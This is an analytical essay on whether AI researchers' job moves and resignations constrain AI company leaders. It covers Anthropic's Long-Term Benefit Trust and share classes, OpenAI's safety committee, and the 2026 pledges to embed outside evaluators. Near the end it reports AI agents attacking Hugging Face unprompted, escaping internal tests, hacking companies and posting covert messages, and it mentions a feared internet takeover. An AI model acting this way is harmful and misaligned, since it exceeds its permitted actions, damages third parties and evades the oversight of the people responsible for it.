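If researchers want constrained leaders, that preference should be clearest among people who leave OpenAI for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they felt that safety was not the top priority there. Mann, one of those founders, recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to talk of three "tribes" devoted to safety, research and the start-up, which had to be kept in check with each other. Mann thought this was the wrong approach for a company whose mission was to make advanced AI safe. He objected to safety having to compete with other aims, a problem that a leader with the right priorities could fix without giving up any power.

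Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, publicly criticised OpenAI's attention to safety before joining Anthropic in 2024. Two prominent arrivals in 2026 are harder to interpret, because neither appears to have cited safety or governance as a reason for moving. In January Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI who specialised in how models respond to users' mental health problems, left to work under Leike, according to TechCrunch's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also joined Anthropic. He had left OpenAI two years earlier and started an education company, so his choice is weak evidence about how OpenAI was run in 2026.

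Not every safety leader who left OpenAI belongs in this group. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the departures of its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and its chief futurist, who had once led work on keeping the company to its mission, but names no new employer for any of them. Axios' sources attribute the wider clear-out of executives to strategy and poor performance.

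Colleagues seem to draw people to a company as strongly as its cause does. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. More than 20 OpenAI employees followed Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, to Thinking Machines. One of them was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Anthropic only months before.

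### How shares change the cost of leaving

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which often vest over about four years, and researchers who leave early usually forfeit their unvested shares. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and the share price then rises fivefold. After two years she owns $10 million of stock and would lose another $10 million by resigning. If the price had stayed flat, resigning would have cost her $2 million. A rising share price therefore makes leaving more expensive for researchers with unvested shares, whatever they think of the company's leaders.

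A researcher who leaves a company gives up her unvested shares, and how much that costs her depends on where she goes. Meta could compensate recruits for the shares they gave up, but a university or a small nonprofit could not. Unvested shares are therefore a bigger obstacle to resigning on principle than to joining a richer rival. Figures on moves between companies also leave out people who would have left the industry if they could have afforded to.

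Competition for staff can reduce the money employees lose by leaving. OpenAI let new employees' stock options vest sooner, which helps to attract recruits but gives them less to lose if they later resign. It also paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. DeepMind has instead enforced non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary, according to The Next Web. These delay a move to a rival, though at little financial cost to the researcher.

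Before a public offering, staff may hold valuable shares but have few chances to sell them. Afterwards, usually following a wait of some months, they can sell vested shares on the open market and live on the money. The researcher in the example would still forfeit $10 million by leaving, but that loss may matter little to her if she already has $10 million in the bank.

A wealthy researcher may still not be independent of the company if she keeps her shares, because she gains from whatever raises their price. Even after she resigns, she might oppose a new check on the chief executive because investors dislike it. If she sells her shares, she can criticise the company's leaders with little risk to herself.

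Anthropic's leaders have reportedly worried that financial motives will displace the company's mission. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that this would not make them happy. Others may give more polished answers, since some pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching. Even an honest answer shows only whether a recruit would accept a sacrifice the company chose, not whether they want anyone to be able to force one on its leaders.

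Anthropic has long screened candidates for commitment to its mission, and one of its recruiters says in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that it turns away even top-tier candidates who lack that commitment. Its high retention may therefore partly reflect whom it hires, and a rival that copied its governance might not improve its own retention.

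Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, there is a better way to test whether researchers move there for its mission or for money. DeepMind staff named shares in companies that had not yet gone public as a reason to leave, and Anthropic can no longer offer such shares. If researchers keep moving to Anthropic at the same rate, and its early employees stay once they are free to sell their shares, mission will look like a stronger explanation than money.

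### Safety work and constrained leaders

In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported an OpenAI investor's comment to Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. The investor is anonymous and has a financial interest in the company. If the claim is right, companies with a poor reputation for safety should struggle to keep their best people.

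OpenAI's loss of alignment researchers to Anthropic fits the claim that safety-minded researchers' choice of employer makes AI companies limit their leaders' power, but much of the other evidence does not. Meta attracted leading researchers with pay and computing power, and DeepMind's staff complained about other things. Despite years of criticism over safety, OpenAI hired nearly six researchers in 2025 for each one who left, and in June 2026 it recruited Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models. It is therefore too strong to say that companies must limit their leaders' power. A company that neglects safety will plausibly lose many of its safety researchers, along with some colleagues who share their concerns, and have to pay more to replace them.

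Even this narrower claim is about leaders' priorities, and a chief executive can fund a large safety team or delay a launch on its advice without giving up any power. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to do good safety work. She would have reason to leave for a company with a stronger board only if she doubted the chief executive would keep his word or worried about his successor.

Many researchers seem to choose a leader they trust. Jin and Hagey describe "unwavering allegiance" to particular founders at several start-ups, and people with that kind of trust in a founder may see little need for a check on his power. Researchers also resent control over their work. Yann LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist when the company asked him to report to Wang, and later said that "you don't tell a researcher what to do". He wanted freedom from a manager, which is different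 from wanting the board to be able to dismiss Zuckerberg.

In 2026, some OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who backed states' right to regulate AI safety, and to groups supporting him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*). This is better evidence that employees want AI companies constrained than most job moves are, because the donors spent their own money on a candidate whom Brockman, one of their leaders, wanted to lose. But the donors were a self-selected group, and a safety law need not give anyone the power to remove a chief executive. They were also still working at OpenAI, so they had not made safety regulation a condition of staying.

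The retention studies, the accounts of Meta's offers and the British survey that Belfield cited contain no direct questions to researchers about checks on the chief executive. A useful survey would have researchers choose between pairs of job offers that differed in only a few respects. One job might pay $1 million a year under a founder who controls the board, and the other $900,000 at a company whose independent directors could dismiss the founder, with the same colleagues, computing power and safety budget. Varying the pay gap would show how much salary researchers would give up for this limit on the founder's power. That figure is needed to assess the bargaining condition, and it cannot be worked out from job moves.

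## Governance promises made to win researchers

Researchers have the most bargaining power before they commit to a company, because a founder needs a first team and a company that buys a research lab needs the lab's staff to stay. Researchers' views on a chief executive's power are rarely clear from their job moves, but a few have openly bargained over that power when selling or starting a company.

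### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind, the London company had almost no products, so a buyer would mainly be paying for its researchers. Its founders chose Google in January 2014, partly because, according to press reports, Google agreed to set up an independent ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Facebook reportedly offered the founders more money but no such board. If that is right, they accepted less money in exchange for governance promises, as the theory of compensating differentials predicts. But Google also had vast computing power, so the board may not have been decisive.

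Elon Musk, a member of the ethics board, hosted its first meeting at SpaceX in 2015, and within months he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board never met again. Google did not publish a list of members, and there is no public sign that the board could have stopped Google from doing anything. It probably never limited the company's leaders.

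DeepMind's founders tried again in 2017, seeking a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. According to Lovely, Google raised their pay and the talks continued for years. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks, and that a board of mostly Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

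DeepMind's founders had more leverage before Google bought the company in 2014 than they ever had afterwards, because they could still refuse to sell. Once Google owned the company and its research, they could only leave with whichever colleagues would follow them. They could have made the sale conditional on a charter that gave outside directors a veto, but they seem to have accepted a promise instead.

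The promise about military use did not last either. In 2018, after staff protested over Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated the sale as DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing the change. He and his co-author cited global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. Google's management could delete the list without anyone else's agreement, and the deletion later helped prompt a union drive among DeepMind staff.

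### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders wrote their own rules, so they didn't have to negotiate with a buyer. They left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. Mann attributes the split to OpenAI's attitude to safety, but Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, gave a somewhat different account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He denied leaving because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling products. He said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to take some people you trust and pursue your own vision.

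Neither man's reason required that anyone be able to dismiss the company's leaders, but the founders accepted some constraints anyway. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, and in September 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company was by then more than two years old, so its earliest recruits had joined before they could judge how the trust would work. There is little public evidence that recruits demanded it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who worked on the design and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls it "a kind of modest experiment" in combining profit with the public good.

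### How the trust works

The trust has five seats. According to Lichtenberg, its chair in October 2026 was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. One seat was empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

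*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its prospectus, denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, but their real power is to elect and remove four of the board's seven directors. If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered reckless, they could not forbid it themselves. They would have to persuade their four directors to stop him, or replace any who refused.

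Accounts differ on whether the trust can block anything directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, describes a weaker power. It says Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a change in who owns most of the shares. loops presumed that the warning gives the trust time to act through its directors. That would amount to a veto only if the directors did as the trustees wished.

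The trust's majority on the board has also been unstable. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, which gave its appointees four of the seven seats. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, Amodei, as the company's chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, therefore, he could have won a vote on releasing a model even if all the trust's directors opposed him, provided that the other two shareholder-elected directors supported him. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

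### The founders' share and the employees' vote

Anthropic redesigned its voting rules for its stock-market listing in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock that separate ownership from control almost completely.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
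| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including those for directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
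| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes but own a much smaller share of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders together own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but they would still keep their majority of votes because the Class F share has no economic value and new stock cannot dilute it. That share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

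The extra votes gave Anthropic's leaders more power. They had never had such votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, whose sources said the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. Until the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and the main outside investors, who held preferred stock, elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share now decides all three seats, so investors no longer elect a director of their own. The trust still elects four directors.

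The rules on who can overrule the trust have also changed. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could overrule it, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. The designers saw this power as protection for stockholders against bad trustees. The certificate let nobody convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. loops found no override power there and concluded that it must be in the trust's unpublished agreement.

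In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class E shares would therefore give Anthropic's staff a formal vote on whether a check on their leaders survives, a power employees almost never have. Because the founders would need that vote to cancel the trust's power, the trust would still limit them, though how strongly would depend on the staff.

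Suppose the trust's four directors outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei over a dangerous release. If the procedure for overruling the trust covers such a case, the founders could ask employees to help them reverse the dismissal. Anthropic's researchers would be in much the same position as OpenAI's in November 2023, except that they could vote instead of threatening to quit. They might well side with the founders, either because they trust them or to protect the value of their shares.

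Researchers who resign because they distrust the founders presumably lose their vote over the trust, which leaves the vote to colleagues with more confidence in the founders. The founders' managers also decide whom to hire, so over time they influence who can vote.

Later versions of the prospectus kept this structure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found no substantive change to governance in the first amendment, of 2 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes the same division of votes on its cover. The only difference there is that Anthropic now planned to authorise the employees' stock immediately before the offering closed instead of on its completion.

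Anthropic's reported reasons for the founders' share do not include recruiting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the prospectus as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic does spend heavily on matching donations, which might appeal to mission-driven staff. Rijo reports a $2 billion charge for the programme in the third quarter. But Anthropic's researchers will lose leverage if the company achieves recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz reads as its core business plan and which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals.

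### Whether the trust binds Anthropic's leaders

The best argument that Anthropic's trust limits its leaders' power is that four of the seven directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the founders cannot use their majority of general votes to elect or remove any of those four. Zuckerberg and Musk face no comparable limit. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their stock has no expiry date, so the trust should outlast the founders' special share. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors whom the trust had elected, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

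The listing also weakened an older objection. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the prospectus, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that favored Anthropic's design over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Critics imagined an activist investor buying enough stock to remove the trustees, then installing managers who cared only about profit.

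That takeover now seems unlikely. Outside shareholders together have less than half of the general votes, so they could not form a majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). But the same arrangement makes the founders harder to challenge, so it protects the trust much better from investors than from the founders.

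The founders also helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said this could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions a gamble on their character. He had also seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can presumably overrule him on a release, but only if it learns about the problem in time.

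Founders are well placed to influence what the board hears and whom it considers. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally exclude her from that committee by requiring its members to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust, which was meant to restrain the founders, has enough power over the board to make Anthropic a "controlled company".

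Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' professions support this view. Paul Christiano, an original trustee, was a leading alignment researcher, but he left in 2024 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. A former central banker can recognise a chief executive who misleads his board, but may find it harder to tell whether a safety test was any good, and would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators.

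On balance, the trust does limit Anthropic's leaders, at least on paper, and more than anything at Meta or SpaceX limits theirs. It is much less certain whether the trust would limit them if the trustees and founders clashed. There is no public case of the trust removing a director or stopping a decision the founders wanted. The founders may avoid decisions the trustees would oppose, or the trustees may rarely oppose what the founders want. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing the trustees' disagreements with management. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, which would be a natural place for them.

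### The loosened Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust's directors had an opportunity to resist the founders in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles increasingly dangerous models. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if a model's abilities outran the safeguards the company had ready. The new version dropped that promise. Anthropic would instead consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to say which precautions it thought the whole industry should take.

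Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had grown less willing to regulate, and one company alone would find some of the old policy's safeguards very hard to achieve. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead.

Kaplan's argument has some force, because if a careful company stops and careless ones do not, the careless ones will build the most powerful models. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anyone who had joined because of the promise discovered that Anthropic kept it only until doing so might have meant falling behind its competitors.

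The policy was a process commitment from the start, since Anthropic could rewrite it with its board's approval. The trust had already chosen several directors by then, and there is no public sign that any of them objected. They may have found the reasons persuasive. Either way, having trust-elected directors did not make the company's safety policy binding on its leaders.

The change also did not set off any publicly reported walkout. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned about two weeks before the announcement. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not cite the policy. Many of his colleagues may have agreed with Kaplan. Those who didn't had few better places to go, because no other frontier company was promising to stop on its own. They also held shares in a company that was growing very fast.

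What remains of the policy may soon be tested. Rijo reports that in November Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by AI itself, which would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

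### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Two later groups of founders left OpenAI and, as far as the public record shows, created nothing like the trust. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build safe superintelligence and nothing else, and said their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. This would protect the founders from customers and impatient investors, but it would not limit the founders' own power.

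Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but his own company, Safe Superintelligence, has not announced any outside body that could dismiss him. He became its chief executive when Gross left in 2025. The company may have private agreements with its investors, but a researcher deciding whether to apply would mostly have to trust Sutskever.

Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. News reports that year said her vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Her co-founders reportedly held shares with 100 times the usual votes and let her cast those votes for them. The reports relied on people familiar with the deal, not on a published charter. If the reports are right, neither the other directors nor the other shareholders could remove her.

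Murati was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days during the 2023 crisis, and she may have concluded from it that a divided board could wreck a company. Investors accepted the terms anyway and put in about $2 billion, as did many researchers, including the 20 or more who followed her from OpenAI. Her co-founders apparently could not outvote her, though they could leave, and several had by April 2026.

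### What leaving has produced

People who leave a frontier company to start their own do not reliably make its leaders accountable to anyone else. Anthropic's founders accepted some limits on their own power, Sutskever is not known to have done so, and Murati reportedly arranged to have final say over decisions. All of them recruited from the same small group of researchers and raised money from investors who were very eager to fund AI companies. If scarce researchers had insisted on limits, the three companies should look more alike, so the founders' own views better explain the differences.

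Researchers may still have influenced Anthropic without demanding anything, since its founders were safety-minded researchers who wanted to hire others like them. But a large safety team and a good reputation might have reassured candidates just as well as a trust. The founders also increased their own voting power in 2026, when researchers were eager to join the company. Internal messages from 2021 to 2023 that discussed the trust as a way to recruit people would considerably strengthen the case that researchers had influence.

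OpenAI is an older example. Its founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control advanced AI, and they gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board did so in 2023, and staff helped to reverse the decision. A founder choosing a structure today could conclude that boards need more independence or that founders need more votes, and Anthropic's arrangement includes some of both.

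Researchers who leave to start a company also add a competitor. Anthropic's founders wanted to build AI more carefully than OpenAI did, and their company became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Five years after founding it, they cited their rivals' pace as a reason for no longer promising to stop development. OpenAI's leaders can cite competition from Anthropic in the same way. Even if a new company limits its founders' power more strictly than the old one did, competition between them can make both less willing to slow down.

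## Resignations over safety and governance, and what companies changed afterwards

Most researchers who resign from an AI company over safety do not found a rival, but some publish their reasons. A single departure rarely deprives the company of much labour, so its effect depends largely on who hears about it, such as colleagues, journalists, legislators or the company's directors.

After a wave of resignations in 2024, OpenAI created a board committee on safety, with Altman as a member, and four months later reorganised it without him. Days after a much-publicised resignation in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The timing suggests that the people who left had some influence, but there were other pressures both times.

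### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

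Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, but his statement gave no sign of a dispute. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI under Altman and his colleagues. Leike was much blunter, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

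Leike wanted OpenAI to put more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He did not publicly ask for a body that could overrule Altman.

More safety staff left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, told Fortune in August that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of advanced AI had left. In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such AI, resigned, and the company disbanded his team. He said he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Many of the others gave no public reason, and some may have had better offers.

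The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed the 20% computing power pledge after Leike said OpenAI had not kept it, and promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to the next model. Both promises were commitments about process. The restated pledge was also looser than the original, which was about controlling superhuman AI. Altman now applied the 20% to safety work across the whole company, so OpenAI could presumably count the computing power it used to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers.

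### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike published his criticism, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Altman, three other directors (board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and several senior OpenAI staff. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. It could not stop a release, so it did not limit Altman's power.

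The board changed the committee in September 2024. Altman and Taylor left it, and Zico Kolter became its chair. Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined the board the month before. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined them. The new committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

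The reformed committee limited the leadership's power, but only over releases. Altman could neither overrule it nor abolish it alone. The change was smaller than it looked, because since December 2023 OpenAI's safety framework had let the full board reverse management's decisions about risky models. The reform let a group of directors use a similar power without Altman present. Those directors could still choose not to use it, and only D'Angelo had served on the board that dismissed Altman. State officials strengthened the committee's position in 2025.

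The resignations probably help explain why OpenAI formed the committee in May. The company had just lost both leaders of its work on controlling superhuman AI, and it needed to show that somebody was responsible for safety. But the board had already promised new committees in March, after a law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal. The day it announced the committee, OpenAI also announced that it had begun training its next frontier model, which would have been a natural occasion for a safety review. The departures may have affected the timing and publicity more than the decision to form a committee.

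The resignations explain the September reform less well. By then, five US senators had written to Altman about OpenAI's safety promises and its treatment of employees who raised concerns. California's legislature had passed a bill on the safety of large models, which the governor vetoed later in September. OpenAI was also raising billions of dollars from investors. The company said the committee's own review had recommended the reform, and did not explain why Altman had left the committee.

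Former employees still contributed indirectly, because the senators took up several of their complaints. Resignations could plausibly help limit leaders' power this way, but through pressure from politicians rather than the company's fear of losing more staff. Altman's membership was also an obvious flaw, and outside critics had attacked it from the day OpenAI announced the committee. Without the board's minutes, we can say little more than that the resignations made a reform more likely.

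### Three departures in early 2026

Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public statements in one week of February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, the Anthropic safeguards researcher, who left shortly before the company dropped its promise to pause. Sharma, who planned to study poetry, wrote a letter about "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that he had felt pressure, both in himself and within Anthropic, to set aside what mattered most.

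Sharma did not ask Anthropic to reverse any particular decision or to put a check on its leaders. His letter may have conveyed real unease, but a director who wanted to act on it would not have known what to change.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in an essay in The New York Times. According to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, the essay's title drew a comparison with Facebook's mistakes. Hitzig argued that users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit that information.

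Hitzig also proposed that, if OpenAI had to sell advertising, it should set up either a binding structure with independent oversight of how it used people's data, or a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for users. Either could have limited the power of OpenAI's leaders, but only over data. Of the people who resigned in these waves, she came closest to demanding a limit on leadership, and there is no public sign that OpenAI adopted such a limit. OpenAI could replace one researcher, and advertising promised income from hundreds of millions of people who did not pay for ChatGPT.

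Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She objected chiefly to how the company had made the decision, because it had rushed out the announcement before defining the guardrails.

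OpenAI had amended the agreement before Kalinowski resigned, so her resignation could not have caused the change. Altman had admitted within days that he should not have rushed the agreement, and added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. This was a policy concession, whereas her complaint about the process called for a more lasting change, such as requiring the board to approve military contracts, and OpenAI announced no such rule.

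### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had researched how to train AI models for three years, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they must win the race because no rival would be as responsible.

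In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race cuts corners, including in oversight. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company. He still held shares in OpenAI.

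Several people who stayed at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

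More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days. Leike's post had drawn 6.1 million views in 2024, and Sharma's about 1 million in its first two days, though both were more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because most Americans had turned against new data centres during 2026 and were readier to hear bad news about AI companies. He also points out that people may share an alarming claim because others are sharing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore poor evidence that he was right, but company leaders and politicians still had to respond to it. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

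Coxon urged colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He gave people outside the industry much less guidance, and Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he had not said what anyone should do about the danger. He does not appear to have asked for embedded evaluators or a stronger board.

### The September pledges

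Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive announced a plan to slow AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to every frontier company so that they could verify its promises. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. His later steps, a common limit on the pace of progress among companies in democracies and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, depended on others.

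Altman answered the same day, promising evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI and the right to publish what they found. OpenAI's formal plan ten days later was vaguer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI named no partner, set no terms of access, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. It also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

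The order of events is only weak evidence that Coxon changed Amodei's mind. Coxon had not asked for evaluators, and Amodei gave two other reasons for the change. One was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

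The record before 8 September supports the chief executive's stated reasons, although he might prefer not to admit that a resignation had moved him. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests and hacked companies. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that both developers paused some evaluations afterwards. OpenAI had also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Embedding evaluators therefore extended a response to the incident that was already under way.

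OpenAI's leaders were alarmed before Coxon wrote. Two days earlier Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In July he and some of Anthropic's co-founders had joined more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies in signing an open letter that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, a phrase echoed in Amodei's title.

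Politicians were also applying pressure. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Later in September, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that when OpenAI finally announced its agreements in November, it cited the Accord and not Altman's promise.

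Commercial motives may also have played a part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and objected to letting such a company design its own regulation. A visible safety programme could reassure investors and perhaps forestall stricter rules. That would also explain some of Altman's haste, since he could hardly allow his main competitor to be the only company that let outsiders in.

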